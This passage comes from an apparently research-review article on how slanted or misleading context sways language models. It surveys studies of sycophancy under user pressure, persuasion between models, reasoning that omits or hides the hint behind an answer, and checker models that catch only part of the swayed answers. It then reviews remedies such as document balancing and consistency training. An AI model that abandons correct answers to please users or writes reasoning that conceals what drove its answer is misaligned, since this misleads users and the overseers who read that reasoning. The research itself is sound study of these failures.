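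Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated the test with text closer to supporting material. They added one sentence to each medical question, either invented clinical evidence for a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. They then examined 40 pieces of reasoning in which the same DeepSeek model chose the wrong option without mentioning the added sentence.

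With invented evidence, the probability of the wrong answer typically reached one half about 35% of the way through the reasoning, compared with 72% for an assertion. Evidence seems to shape the early steps, while an assertion has more of its effect near the conclusion. If slanted excerpts act like the invented evidence, they would first influence how the model interprets the tweet. But the researchers didn't compare these results with reasoning from unaltered questions, so the late rise with assertions may only reflect how late models normally settle on an answer.

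All three models in the study chose the wrong option more often after the assertion than after the evidence, so an earlier influence did not necessarily have a larger effect. GPT-5.4, for example, chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% after the evidence. Chua and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-3.5, which followed an argument for a wrong option far more often than a bare suggestion. Their argument gave the model steps to copy, whereas a single sentence of evidence leaves the model to work out what it implies. The models also differ, so the length and form of the material may not fully explain the opposite results.

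The reverse experiment keeps the opinion in the prompt and replaces the reasoning. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues ran it on models that answer questions about images in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026). They collected questions that a model answered correctly, then had a user assert a wrong answer in five ways, such as writing "The answer is" followed by the wrong option, or claiming expertise. For the replacement test, they used questions on which a model switched to the wrong answer all five times.

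The researchers replaced the reasoning that the model had written under pressure with the correct reasoning it had given for the original prompt. They kept the image and the user's assertion. The model then produced only a final answer.

| Share of swayed answers that became correct | Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | Grok-4.2-Reasoning | GPT-5.4-Mini | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 95.6% of 45 | 93.9% of 49 | 50.0% of 50 | 79.2% of 144 |
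| Pathology images, yes or no | 0% of 5 | 44.7% of 47 | 22.0% of 50 | 31.4% of 102 |

On the mathematical problems, the answers mostly followed the restored reasoning, so the corrupted reasoning had caused many of the wrong answers. On the pathology images, the answers usually followed the user's assertion even when the reasoning was correct, which is strong evidence for the answer route. The contrast doesn't depend on Gemini's five pathology answers. Without Gemini, 72% of answers followed the restored reasoning on the mathematical problems and 33% did on the pathology images.

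The restored reasoning probably included its conclusion, which a model could copy without following the steps. So the results show that the text before the answer matters, but not which part of it matters. The effect also varied with the user's wording. Restoring the reasoning corrected 40% of answers when the user simply stated the wrong answer as fact, and 62% to 67% with the other four wordings.

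The researchers suggest that correct reasoning helps most when a model has to derive the answer in several steps. A pathology question requires less derivation because the model has to judge an image. If this is right, stance detection may be more like the pathology question, and a model could write a fair interpretation of a tweet but still give the label that the excerpt favours.

Islam and colleagues also found that the reasoning and the answer were nearly always both swayed or both unswayed. This need not conflict with the sudden switches that Feng and colleagues describe. Islam and colleagues count reasoning as swayed if it reaches the correct answer and then reverses without new evidence, so a sudden switch within the reasoning would count as agreement between the reasoning and the answer.

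### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Models often don't mention the cue that changed their answer in their written reasoning. In 2023 experiments, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A, and the models often chose A again. According to the review *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models never mentioned the order of the options in their reasoning, and they wrote detailed justifications even for wrong answers.

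Newer models trained to reason did somewhat better. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internals indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 so that its calculation would end at 4.

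In Young's tests of 12 open models, the reasoning acknowledged a suggested answer in 53.9% of the cases where the suggestion had changed the model's choice. Across all kinds of hint, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

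Reasoning can omit a hint and still be relevant to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They sampled reasoning repeatedly for questions on which a professor's hint had changed the answer. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was close to 90% for a small Gemma model but below 50% for two Llama models.

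They also took reasoning that didn't mention the hint and replaced it with three dots, leaving the hint in the prompt. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases, and in one setting it did so in 60%. In those cases, the written reasoning had affected the answer even though it left out the hint. In the other cases, the hint was enough to produce the same answer without the reasoning. The reasoning may still have had an effect when it was there, since either one could have been sufficient.

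A mention can also be misleading when the opinion comes with supporting material. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that reasoning mentioned the added sentence 81% to 98% of the time, and mentioned invented evidence more often than a bare assertion. But they counted any restatement of the evidence as a mention. Reasoning that repeats a slanted claim about face masks as an established fact would count, even though a reader couldn't tell from it that the claim affected the label.

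### Checking reasoning for bias

Three checks are therefore more useful than searching for sentences that mention the excerpt: whether the reasoning considers another reading of the tweet, whether each claim about the tweet's author comes from the tweet, and whether the label follows from the argument. A search for mentions would miss some labels that the excerpt swayed and flag many sound ones.

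Linzmayer and Elhadad tested whether a second model could do this kind of checking. GPT-4.1 mini read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scored how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of answers to unaltered questions, it caught 46% of the swayed answers. It caught 78% when its instructions described typical signs of influence, such as an answer that appears late without support from the earlier steps.

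The researchers wrote those instructions after studying the same data, so 78% is probably too high. The checker could also compare medical claims with the original case, which helped it detect invented evidence, but a tweet contains much less to check against.

Suppose an excerpt has swayed 50,000 labels out of a million. Even a checker that performed this well would catch 39,000 of them and miss 11,000. It would also flag 5% of the other 950,000, or 47,500 sound labels, so more than half of its warnings would be false. The checker could help someone choose which labels to review, but it couldn't certify the ones it didn't flag.

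The full reasoning often isn't available, because the developers of leading models withhold it. When the checker had only the visible response, it caught at most 32% of swayed answers for any of the three models.

Comparing prompts would be more reliable than reading the reasoning. The zero-shot procedure that Nguyen and Kim used asks for the reasoning and the label in separate requests. Researchers could have the model write the reasoning with and without the excerpt, then ask for the label with and without it, which would fill in all four cells of the table for real tweets. None of the experiments described here did this with slanted encyclopedia text. If the labels still favoured the excerpt's side when only the first request included the excerpt, the slant would already be in the reasoning.

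## Trained reasoning and longer thinking

A model prompted with "Let's think step by step" may never have learned to do so well. Models with trained reasoning have practiced it, and they often recheck a step or try another approach before answering. This might help them distinguish a slanted excerpt from the views of a tweet's author. In experiments, trained reasoning usually produces more correct answers and makes models somewhat harder to argue out of those answers. But false facts in the prompt can remove most of that advantage, and there is little good evidence that longer thinking reduces bias.

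### Arguments from another model

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested both kinds of reasoning by having models try to talk each other out of correct answers. They used almost 10,000 four-option exam questions and kept only those that the target model first answered correctly. A second model, the persuader, was told to assume a wrong answer was "completely true" and explain why it made sense. The target then read the explanation and answered again. The *persuasion rate* is the share of answers that switched to the wrong option.

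Three of the seven models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B) have a thinking mode that can be switched on and off, so the researchers could compare each model with and without it. Turning on the target's thinking lowered its persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader sent only its finished explanation, and by 10.4 points when the persuader also sent its own thinking. There was more persuasion to prevent in the second case, because adding the persuader's thinking raised the rate by 21 points on average.

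Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of models without trained reasoning lowered the persuasion rate only slightly, and by less than thinking mode did. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different models. The standard prompt also included an instruction to answer with a single letter and no explanation, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers removed this instruction when they added the phrase. If they kept it, the models may have written hardly any reasoning.

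Still, the weak effect contrasts with the large one Feng and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B when suggestions came without arguments. The persuasion experiment also tested Qwen2.5-7B, one of its two models without trained reasoning. Perhaps step-by-step prompting protects less against an argument than against a bare opinion, but the prompts differ too much to be sure.

Models were easier to persuade on the researchers' 1,000 debatable claims than on exam questions. In a smaller test, models rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and the researchers scored how far each rating moved, from 0 for no movement to 1 for reaching the persuader's target. Zhao and colleagues cite one pair of models in which thinking cut Hunyuan-7B's score from 0.87 to 0.53. With the other three persuaders, thinking made almost no difference (0.90 to 0.86, 0.90 to 0.87, and 0.79 both times). These results are weak support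 for the idea that thinking protects a model on matters of opinion.

In one example, a thinking model was persuaded by the reasoning route described earlier. The question was which animals' influenza viruses had caused most pandemics, and the persuader argued for "humans" on the grounds that a virus must adapt to people before it can spread among them. The target went through this argument point by point in its thinking, concluded that adaptation was what mattered, and answered "humans".

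### Length and repetition

Thinking text may persuade because it contains good reasons, or just because it makes the message longer. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues had Hunyuan-7B try to persuade Qwen2.5-7B, and replaced the thinking in Hunyuan-7B's messages with other text.

| Text sent along with the explanation | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan-7B's own thinking | 65.8% |
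| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random words and word fragments of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Gemini's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

Filler was almost as persuasive as real thinking, and repetition was more persuasive. The rate rose from 47.0% with 20 tokens of filler to 67.8% with 1,000. It was about 73% when filler surrounded a single statement of the conclusion, and stating the conclusion ten times did not raise it further.

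The content of the thinking still mattered, since Gemini's thinking made the message less persuasive than no thinking did. The researchers attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Gemini is a stronger model, so its thinking may also have pointed towards the right answer.

Persuasion may not explain all of filler's effect. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, so a model confused by hundreds of meaningless tokens might choose D more often for some other reason. When the researchers swapped the two positions, the pattern across models held but the rates changed.

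In one example, they also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, each token of the persuader's conclusion received about 20 times as much attention as each token of the explanation (0.63% against 0.03%). When they hid the conclusion, the model no longer switched its answer. This fits the idea that the model copies conclusions without weighing the reasons for them, but hiding the conclusion also hides the suggested answer. The researchers warn that attention doesn't establish cause.

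An encyclopedia excerpt doesn't label the tweet, so a model can't copy a label from it, but the excerpt can repeat a slant in different words. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), paraphrases of one document often moved models about as much as separate documents did. Step-by-step prompting helped little, because the models' beliefs after reasoning stayed close to those they had already formed from the documents.

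The filler test can't show whether thinking protects against length, because Qwen2.5-7B has no thinking mode. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) offers some evidence that it does. The small model Qwen3-4B judged other models' answers, and thinking raised its consistency from 73.9% to 83.5% in a test of bias towards wordy answers.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a prompt that tells the target model to look for misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements in the message, explain why they shouldn't count, and rely on its own knowledge. This lowered the persuasion rate for several models. But the prompt both warns the model and lets it reason before giving the final letter, so the improvement could come from either. Nguyen and Kim's reasoning prompts have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues add that their prompt can stop a model from accepting good corrections.

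### False facts

A second paper led by the same researcher, *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), seems to support the opposite conclusion. It reports that misleading information severely reduces accuracy and that thinking makes the drop larger.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote six short pieces of background for each of 6,828 school science and language questions. Two were helpful, two were on topic but irrelevant, and two were misleading, meaning they contradicted the lesson that came with the question. Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B then answered the questions with thinking off and on.

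| Accuracy (%), thinking off → on | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No background | 86.35 → 96.22 | 70.09 → 83.06 |
| Two helpful snippets | 90.57 → 96.91 | 80.71 → 91.60 |
| Two irrelevant snippets | 86.17 → 94.86 | 72.99 → 82.47 |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.76 → 93.01 | 74.40 → 83.26 |
| Two misleading snippets | 74.87 → 77.03 | 63.59 → 62.48 |

With two misleading snippets, Qwen3-8B lost 11.48 points without thinking and 19.19 with it. The drop was larger with thinking, yet the model still ended up 2.16 points better off for having thought. These are two descriptions of the same change:

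extra loss with thinking = 19.19 − 11.48 = 7.71

fall in the benefit of thinking = 9.87 − 2.16 = 7.71

Thinking makes the drop in accuracy larger, but final accuracy is still higher with thinking on. The claim that "thinking amplifies the error" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as "protection", since either can refer to the drop or to the final accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, leaving thinking on is the better choice even if some of the background is false.

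The drop is larger with thinking even relative to the higher starting point. Qwen3-8B's number of correct answers fell by 13% without thinking and 20% with it, and Hunyuan-7B's fell by 9% and 25%. Evidently, the models easily lost many of the correct answers they had gained by thinking.

Given two misleading snippets, Hunyuan-7B scored 1.11 points lower with thinking than without. This is the only such case among the paper's 26 comparisons, and it may be chance. Without background, thinking changed whether Hunyuan-7B was right on 28% of questions. If it changed a similar share here, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points. Whether or not the drop is chance, thinking's 13-point advantage had disappeared.

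One of the questions suggests why. It describes a restaurant that nobody goes to anymore because it's too crowded, and asks whether this is a paradox or an apostrophe (a figure of speech in which the speaker addresses someone absent). A misleading snippet defines a paradox as a statement that exaggerates for emphasis. A model that accepts this definition and applies it carefully has a reason to reject "paradox", the right answer, so better reasoning doesn't help until the model questions the definition.

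Thinking helped more when the prompt also contained information to weigh against the false snippet. With one helpful and one misleading snippet, thinking added 7.25 points for Qwen3-8B and 8.86 for Hunyuan-7B. A model's own knowledge can serve the same purpose. In *IRB* (2026), a test of factual questions with retrieved documents, reasoning models were more reliable than others when they knew the answer and the documents were wrong. But all the models reasoned less when they had documents to rely on, so supporting material may weaken the protection that reasoning is supposed to provide.

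### A user who insists

Jittham (2026) tested models over several turns in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*. The paper uses "agentic scaffolding" to mean the requests to reconsider or revise that a model receives during a longer task. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated; half were genuine. In the main test, the user then told the model it was wrong, asserted the opposite and asked it to reconsider.

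Under this pressure, the share of reviews that the models called truthful rose by 11.3 percentage points for the three reasoning models and 11.0 for the other three. Jittham concludes that reasoning gives models a better starting point but does not protect them from this drift.

The share of answers called "truthful" doesn't suit that conclusion, because the user always contradicted the model. A model that gave in would switch from "truthful" to "deceptive" as readily as the reverse, so the share could stay the same while many answers changed. GPT-4.1 also started at 92.5%, which left little room for a rise and pulled down the average rise for models without trained reasoning.

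The rate at which models abandoned correct answers is more relevant. By the paper's counts, the reasoning models abandoned 27% of their correct first answers and the other models 39%, which would suggest that reasoning gives some protection. But one of the three reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, may have run without reasoning, since the paper mentions enabling it only for the other two.

However, the reported figures can't all be right. GPT-4.1 first called 7.5% of the reviews deceptive, so at most 7.5% could switch to "truthful". The model reportedly changed 15.5% of its answers, so at least 8% must have switched to "deceptive", and the share called truthful should have fallen. But the reported share rose to 96.5%. Until someone resolves this, the study is poor evidence for or against trained reasoning.

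### Requested and actual thinking

If reasoning corrects bias, more of it should correct more. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short management scenarios covering six biases known from human psychology. One is anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Each scenario had a version with the biasing feature and one without, and models answered on a numbered scale of 7 or 11 options. The bias score is

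s = k × (average answer with the feature − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the shift people usually show. If an irrelevant high number moves the average answer on an 11-option scale from 5.0 to 6.6, the score is 1.6 / 10 = 0.16.

Kraishan requested thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and recorded how many tokens the models actually used.

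| Average thinking tokens used | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| Limit 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| Limit 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| Limit 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

An eightfold increase in the limit barely changed how much most of the models thought. GPT-5.1 used the same amount at all three positive limits because the service relaying the requests converted all three to the same effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit and kept thinking even when told not to. A study that reported only the requested limits would have compared nearly identical conditions and concluded that more thinking has no effect.

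Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens used and found that the size of the bias didn't reliably fall in any model as thinking increased. Reasoning models also weren't less biased than comparable models without reasoning. Their average score was 0.031 higher, with a margin of error that includes zero. The thinking was fairly short, with Claude Haiku 4.5 averaging 620 tokens at most, so these results can't rule out a benefit from much longer deliberation.

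On the anchoring scenarios, Kraishan also tried an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five scenarios, which more thinking had not done. But the average anchoring score fell by only 0.015, from 0.163, and with so few scenarios the drop could be due to chance (p = .057). A similar instruction for stance detection would have the model describe the excerpt's slant before labelling the tweet, which might work better or worse.

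*DERELAB* (2026) reports a more favourable result from testing whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence counts against it. Confirmation bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type, but Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on had almost none on one of the two types. These are logic problems with definite answers that a model can work out by thinking, whereas Kraishan's scenarios, like stance detection, require judgement calls.

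### Why length is a poor guide

Researchers could also compare long and short reasoning from the same model at the same setting. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, show how this can mislead. They asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet under which an estimate above a certain threshold would send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause, or the reverse. An unbiased model should land on the good side half the time, and the bias score is

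bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

The score was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.16 for GPT-5.6. In most models, bias was lower when reasoning was longer, which looks like evidence that reasoning helps.

In an invented example, a model's first estimate lands on the good side in 50 of 100 attempts, and in those cases it stops and answers. In the other 50 it keeps revising, and 25 of them end up on the good side. All the short pieces of reasoning then end on the good side, for a bias of 1, and half the long ones do, for a bias of 0. The first estimates had no bias, so the extra reasoning created the overall bias of 0.5, even though the long pieces look unbiased on their own.

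Something like this may be happening in real models. Betley and colleagues found that models tend to reason longer when their first estimate falls on the bad side, and that in every model the last estimate in the reasoning was more biased than the first. They also found that Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings. This is better evidence that longer reasoning helps, because the researchers chose the setting, so it didn't depend on the model's first estimate. A higher setting may lower the bias overall even if the estimates still drift towards the good cause during the reasoning.

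The same problem would arise with slanted excerpts. A model may reason longer when the excerpt suggests a different label from the tweet, and these are also the cases where the excerpt can cause errors. Longer reasoning could then be correlated with more errors even if it prevented some.

### Slanted but true text

How much thinking protects a model probably depends on what is wrong with the added text. A false fact conflicts with something the model may know, and an argument for a wrong answer contains a flaw the model may find. A slanted but true encyclopedia excerpt may contain neither. To ignore the slant, the model has to recognize that the excerpt isn't evidence of what the tweet's author thinks, and checking each sentence for accuracy won't reveal that. So neither paper by Zhao's group settles how thinking affects stance labels.

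Kraishan's framing scenarios come closer to opinionated context because they present the same facts as gains or losses. The wording affected the models in the opposite direction to people, with an average score of −0.336, and more thinking didn't reliably change this. Models can evidently overcorrect, which is also a risk when a prompt warns them about an excerpt's stance.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories would sway two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, when they had to make decisions according to stated rules. The stories did not shift the outcome in any of the nine scenarios. This is reassuring for decisions that a rule can settle, but interpreting an ambiguous sentence like "They have rights too" is different, because no rule determines whom "they" refers to.

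Reasoning also changes how strongly different parts of a prompt influence a model. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off. In choices about whom to treat first, reasoning reduced the effect of social pressure, such as a user's stated preference, by 65% on average. On a test of social stereotypes, it reduced that effect only slightly. In both cases, reasoning more than tripled the effect of worked examples in the prompt, apparently because the models took the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. A model with trained reasoning might therefore learn more from examples that pair one excerpt with every label, but it would probably also be misled more by examples whose labels happen to match the excerpt's slant.

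### Recent models

Newer models can miss or disregard flaws in a conversation that they detect when reviewing the claim alone. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure such as customer retention. One source sometimes backed its claim with an impossibly narrow margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5 identified this flaw every time when it reviewed the claim alone. In the chat, its reasoning questioned the margin in only 15% of cases, and it still endorsed the source in about two thirds of those. Turning thinking on or off did not fix the problem.

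Similarly, an excerpt's hostility to face masks may affect a model's labels even if the model correctly identifies that hostility when asked. Trained reasoning doesn't reliably stop models from following plain assertions either. In image experiments by Islam and colleagues, five recent models followed a user's flat statement of a wrong answer 58% of the time on average.

Developers describe their own tests of new models in documents called system cards or model cards. According to Betley and colleagues, recent cards for Claude models report high honesty overall, but on most of the tests in *Value Leakage* the same models gave biased answers without disclosing the bias. They add that tests with hints have become less informative because recent models often ignore the hints. A good result on a bare suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats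 a slanted document.

None of the experiments described here compares a leading model of late 2026 with and without thinking on slanted but true documents. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 one-sided factual documents, but in the comparison described earlier they varied a warning rather than thinking. Several flagship models can no longer be tested without thinking, because users can't switch it off. Researchers could instead compare favourable and hostile excerpts at low and high effort, as long as they record how many thinking tokens the model uses.

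## What reduces the pull of stance-laden material

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from drifting toward the stance of the material it is given, so people who use such material may also need to change the material, the prompt or the model. With one-sided documents, changing the material has worked much better than adding a warning to the prompt. Training the model can greatly weaken the kind of influence it targets, but it may also make the model ignore useful information.

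### Leaving the material out

The simplest remedy is to omit the stance-laden material. In Nguyen and Kim's direct-answering tests, accuracy was higher without it in 91 of the 96 comparisons. In the other five, all on the SemEval tweets with either Qwen2.5-3B or Claude 3 Haiku, adding the material raised accuracy but lowered macro F1. For example, the hostile rewrite raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 4.6 points but lowered its macro F1 by 0.8 points, probably because the model chose "against", the most common label in that dataset, more often.

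Omitting the text takes no extra work and prevents anyone from influencing the labels by editing an encyclopedia, a risk that Nguyen and Kim point out. But the model then loses facts it may need, such as Hillary Clinton's connection to Benghazi. Short descriptions of the target helped in experiments by Beck and colleagues, so some background may be worth including. Someone with a large labelling job could check by labelling a few hundred tweets by hand and scoring the model on them with and without the text.

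### Removing opinions before the model answers

A model can also strip the opinions from a prompt before answering it. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) tested this with Llama-2-70B-chat in *System 2 Attention (IS SOMETHING YOU MIGHT NEED TOO)*. They first gave the model the user's text and asked it to extract the question and any context that isn't the user's opinion. In a second request, they gave it only the extracted text and asked for an unbiased answer.

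In one example, a user asks which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and adds that it might be Johnny Depp. The model agrees and invents a history of Depp in the band when it is given the whole prompt, but correctly names Keanu Reeves when it is given only the extracted question.

The researchers used 200 trivia prompts with remarks that suggested the correct answer, suggested a wrong one or rejected the correct one.

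| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's remark | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| Original prompt and extracted text together | 74.5% |
| Extracted text only | 80.3% |
| Question without any remark | 82.0% |

The remarks lowered the score by 19.2 points, and the full procedure recovered 17.5 of them. The procedure recovered only 11.7 when the original prompt stayed next to the extracted text, so the remarks still influenced the answer even though the model also had a clean version.

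Adding "Let's think step by step" did not help in the same experiment, possibly because it leaves the remark in the prompt, whereas extraction removes it. Similarly, on mathematics problems, an irrelevant sentence on the same topic as the problem lowered the model's accuracy even though the model always wrote out its steps. Removing irrelevant sentences before the model solved the problems raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. The model is old, so these figures are a poor guide to how much a current model would gain.

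The procedure requires the model to regenerate the context, which takes a lot of computation when the context is long. Weston and Sukhbaatar also noticed that weaker models can make copying mistakes, such as cutting off the end of a long poem.

The danger is more serious in stance detection because the tweet is itself an opinion, so a model told to remove opinions might remove the words it has to label. The rewriting request should therefore contain only the excerpt. Nguyen and Kim used the same excerpt for every tweet about a target, so a model would need to rewrite each excerpt only once, and a person could check the results for all 12 targets.

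Rewriting can't recover arguments that the original text leaves out, though. In the invented abortion excerpt from the beginning, a model could replace "ending an unborn life" with "abortion", but the excerpt would still give only the opponents' argument.

### Balancing the documents

Yang and colleagues tried adding the missing side. They studied systems that search a document collection and pass the best matches to a model. Their *stance score* averages the model's answers, counting each as +1 (supporting), −1 (opposing) or 0 (neutral). It leaves out refusals and answers blocked by a content filter, because counting them as neutral would make a model look more balanced than it is.

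The researchers had a language model write one-sided documents from real arguments on 42 contested topics. People checked 252 of the 588 documents and found that the sources supported every verifiable claim. The researchers then added different numbers of these documents to the collection, always favoring one side.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.043 without added documents. It scored +0.115 when supporting documents made up an average of 6.4% of the argument documents on a topic, and +0.373 when they made up 18.9%. With opposing documents, the score went from −0.129 to −0.325. True statements from one side were enough to shift the answers, so checking the facts would not have caught the problem.

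To counter this, a small classifier labels the 20 best-matching documents as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system passes on the best two supporting, two opposing and one neutral. If one kind is missing, it searches down to the fiftieth match, and if that fails, it fills the gap with the next best documents of any kind. The full method also includes the warning described earlier about unbalanced documents.

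The full method brought the score closer to zero in all eight combinations of side and concentration, by 0.106 to 0.350. The two smallest improvements, both at the lowest concentration, could be due to chance. At the two highest concentrations, the researchers also tested the method's parts separately.

| Stance score | No remedy | Warning only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting documents, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
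| Supporting documents, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing documents, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing documents, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Balancing alone removed 0.186 to 0.287 of the slant, while the warning alone removed 0.019 to 0.130. With opposing documents, balancing alone returned the score to about where it was without documents.

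Balancing does not work only by keeping out the added documents. The researchers compared it with a standard technique that selects documents with different content, though such documents can still all argue for the same side. When opposing documents were added to the collection, the standard technique passed on slightly fewer of them than balancing did (0.90 per question against 0.99), but its score was −0.148.

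The full method also worked with four other models. With supporting documents at the highest concentration, their scores fell from between +0.318 and +0.495 to between +0.045 and +0.063. The method adds little delay. Labelling 20 documents takes about 1.5% as long as generating an answer if the classifier runs on a graphics processor, or 16% on an ordinary processor. In a collection without added documents, a second model rated the answers' coverage of the arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the method and 4.0 without it, and the answers' accuracy hardly changed.

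Balancing depends on the classifier, which can mistake which position a document opposes. When the question was whether electronic voting machines are the best way to vote, two documents defended the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled both as opposing the machines, so the model received four documents supporting the machines, one neutral document and none opposing the machines. The classifier mislabelled at least one of the five chosen documents for about a quarter of the questions. For 10 of the 420 combinations of question and collection, it found no neutral document.

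A score near zero can also hide slanted answers. If half of the answers strongly support their propositions and half strongly oppose theirs, the score is zero even though no answer is balanced. Equal quotas make sense only for contested questions, because on a factual question they would give a false claim as much space as a true one.

None of these studies tested balanced context on tweets. A model that received both a favourable and a hostile excerpt about face masks might drift less in either direction. But balancing would only cancel an influence that shouldn't be there, and the added text can lower accuracy even when it isn't deliberately slanted.

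### Changing only the prompt

A warning takes almost no effort to add and needs no access to the documents or the model, but its effect is limited. In Weston and Sukhbaatar's experiment, telling the model to answer without bias recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to users' remarks. With this instruction, the model was right 38% of the time when the user suggested a wrong answer and 92% of the time when the user suggested the correct one, compared with 82% when there was no remark. The model was evidently still following the user in both cases.

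Nguyen and Kim's reasoning prompts included warnings, but losses remained in most cases. The instructions against misleading statements and irrelevant numbers discussed earlier had small or uncertain effects. Prompts are limited with one-sided documents partly because they can instruct a model to weigh both sides but can't supply the arguments that the documents omit. The model has to find those in its own knowledge.

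A warning is more useful when combined with another remedy. When supporting documents were at their highest concentration, adding a warning to balanced documents lowered the stance score from +0.153 to +0.024. A clear warning might work better in stance detection, which requires no opposing arguments, than it did on contested questions.

### Training on labelled tweets

Nguyen and Kim also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on labelled tweets with the added text in the prompt. They used low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model while its original parameters stay fixed. An adapter's *rank* determines its size. They trained each adapter on one target and one kind of text, with three passes over the training tweets.

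| Effect of the added text on accuracy | Average change (points) | Cases with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3.28 | 32 of 48 |
| After training, rank 16 | −0.07 | 20 of 48 |
| After training, rank 32 | −0.41 | 25 of 48 |

Nguyen and Kim conclude that training reduces the harm without eliminating it, but their figures are also consistent with no remaining harm. If the text had no effect after training, roughly half of the 48 cases would still show a loss by chance. At rank 16, the results had a standard deviation of 2.30 points across cases, which gives the average a standard error of about 0.3, so the average of −0.07 is indistinguishable from zero. A small remaining loss is more plausible at rank 32.

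But the test of this training may not have included the deliberately slanted rewrites. Two models and 12 targets make 24 combinations, so 48 cases can cover only two of the four kinds of text. The average loss before training was 3.28 points, which is closer to what the main results imply for the plain Wikipedia excerpt and the web summary (about 3.4) than for all four kinds (about 4.7). If the experiment used those two kinds, it shows that training can stop ordinary background text from doing harm, which is a weaker result than resistance to slanted text.

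The adapters also need labelled tweets for each target, from 316 for climate change to 6,362 for Donald Trump. Like WS-BERT, a model trained this way could learn to ignore the text. Someone with enough labelled tweets to train an adapter could therefore omit the text and lose almost nothing on average. It is unknown how such a model would handle a new target or an excerpt slanted after training.

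### Training for consistency

*Consistency training* needs no correct labels. It trains a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains an influence that shouldn't matter. In the version that Chua and colleagues introduced, GPT-3.5 first answered each question without any suggestion. The researchers then added a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen option and trained the model to reproduce its earlier response. If y is the response to the question alone, the training minimises

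loss = −log P(y | question + suggestion)

Half of the responses contained step-by-step reasoning and half contained only an answer. A control model trained on its own responses without suggestions, to show how much of the effect comes from further training alone. The models then answered new types of question with step-by-step reasoning.

| Extra answers that followed the influence (points) | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
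|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Average of eight influences not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

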